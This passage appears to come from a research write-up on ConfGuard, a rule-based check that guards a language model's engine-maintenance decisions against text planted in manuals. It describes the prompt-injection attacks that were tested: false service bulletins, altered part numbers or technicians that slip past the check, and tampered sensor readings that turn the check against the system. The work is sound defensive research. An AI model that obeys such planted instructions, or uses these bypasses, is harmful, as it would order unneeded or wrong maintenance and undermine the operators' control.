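Ideally, an attacker could satisfy a rule only by giving up the attack. ConfGuard's second check comes close to this. The language model reads maintenance manuals, where an attacker may plant text such as a false service bulletin that orders an immediate replacement. It then decides how urgently to act, choosing to maintain the engine now, inspect it or do nothing. A program compares this choice with the one that a fixed rule derives from the sensor-based prediction. If the two differ, the program rejects the decision and lets the language model try once more.

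Planted text can't change the sensor readings, so it can't change what the fixed rule requires. An attacker who knows the rule can ask only for the decision the system would have made anyway. In 300 attempts, planted text never changed the urgency of the final decision, whereas it did in 29% of attempts when written instructions were the language model's only protection. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that this result follows from the design, so the experiment mainly confirms that the program works as intended.

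ConfGuard protects only the choice of urgency. When the planted text left the urgency correct but changed the part number, the technician or the appointment, the attack succeeded 16% of the time with ConfGuard and 18% without it. Those harmful orders passed the check. Adding another program that tracks whether a value came from an untrusted document reduced the success rate to zero.

The urgency check also depends on sensor readings that haven't been tampered with. When the researchers altered the readings and turned off the monitor on the predictions, the system made the harmful decision 88% of the time with the urgency check and 54% without it. The language model had often responded cautiously to the false predictions by ordering an inspection. The urgency check rejected the inspection because it didn't match the false prediction, and the language model then ordered the unnecessary maintenance.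 With both the monitor and the urgency check running, the rate fell to 12%.
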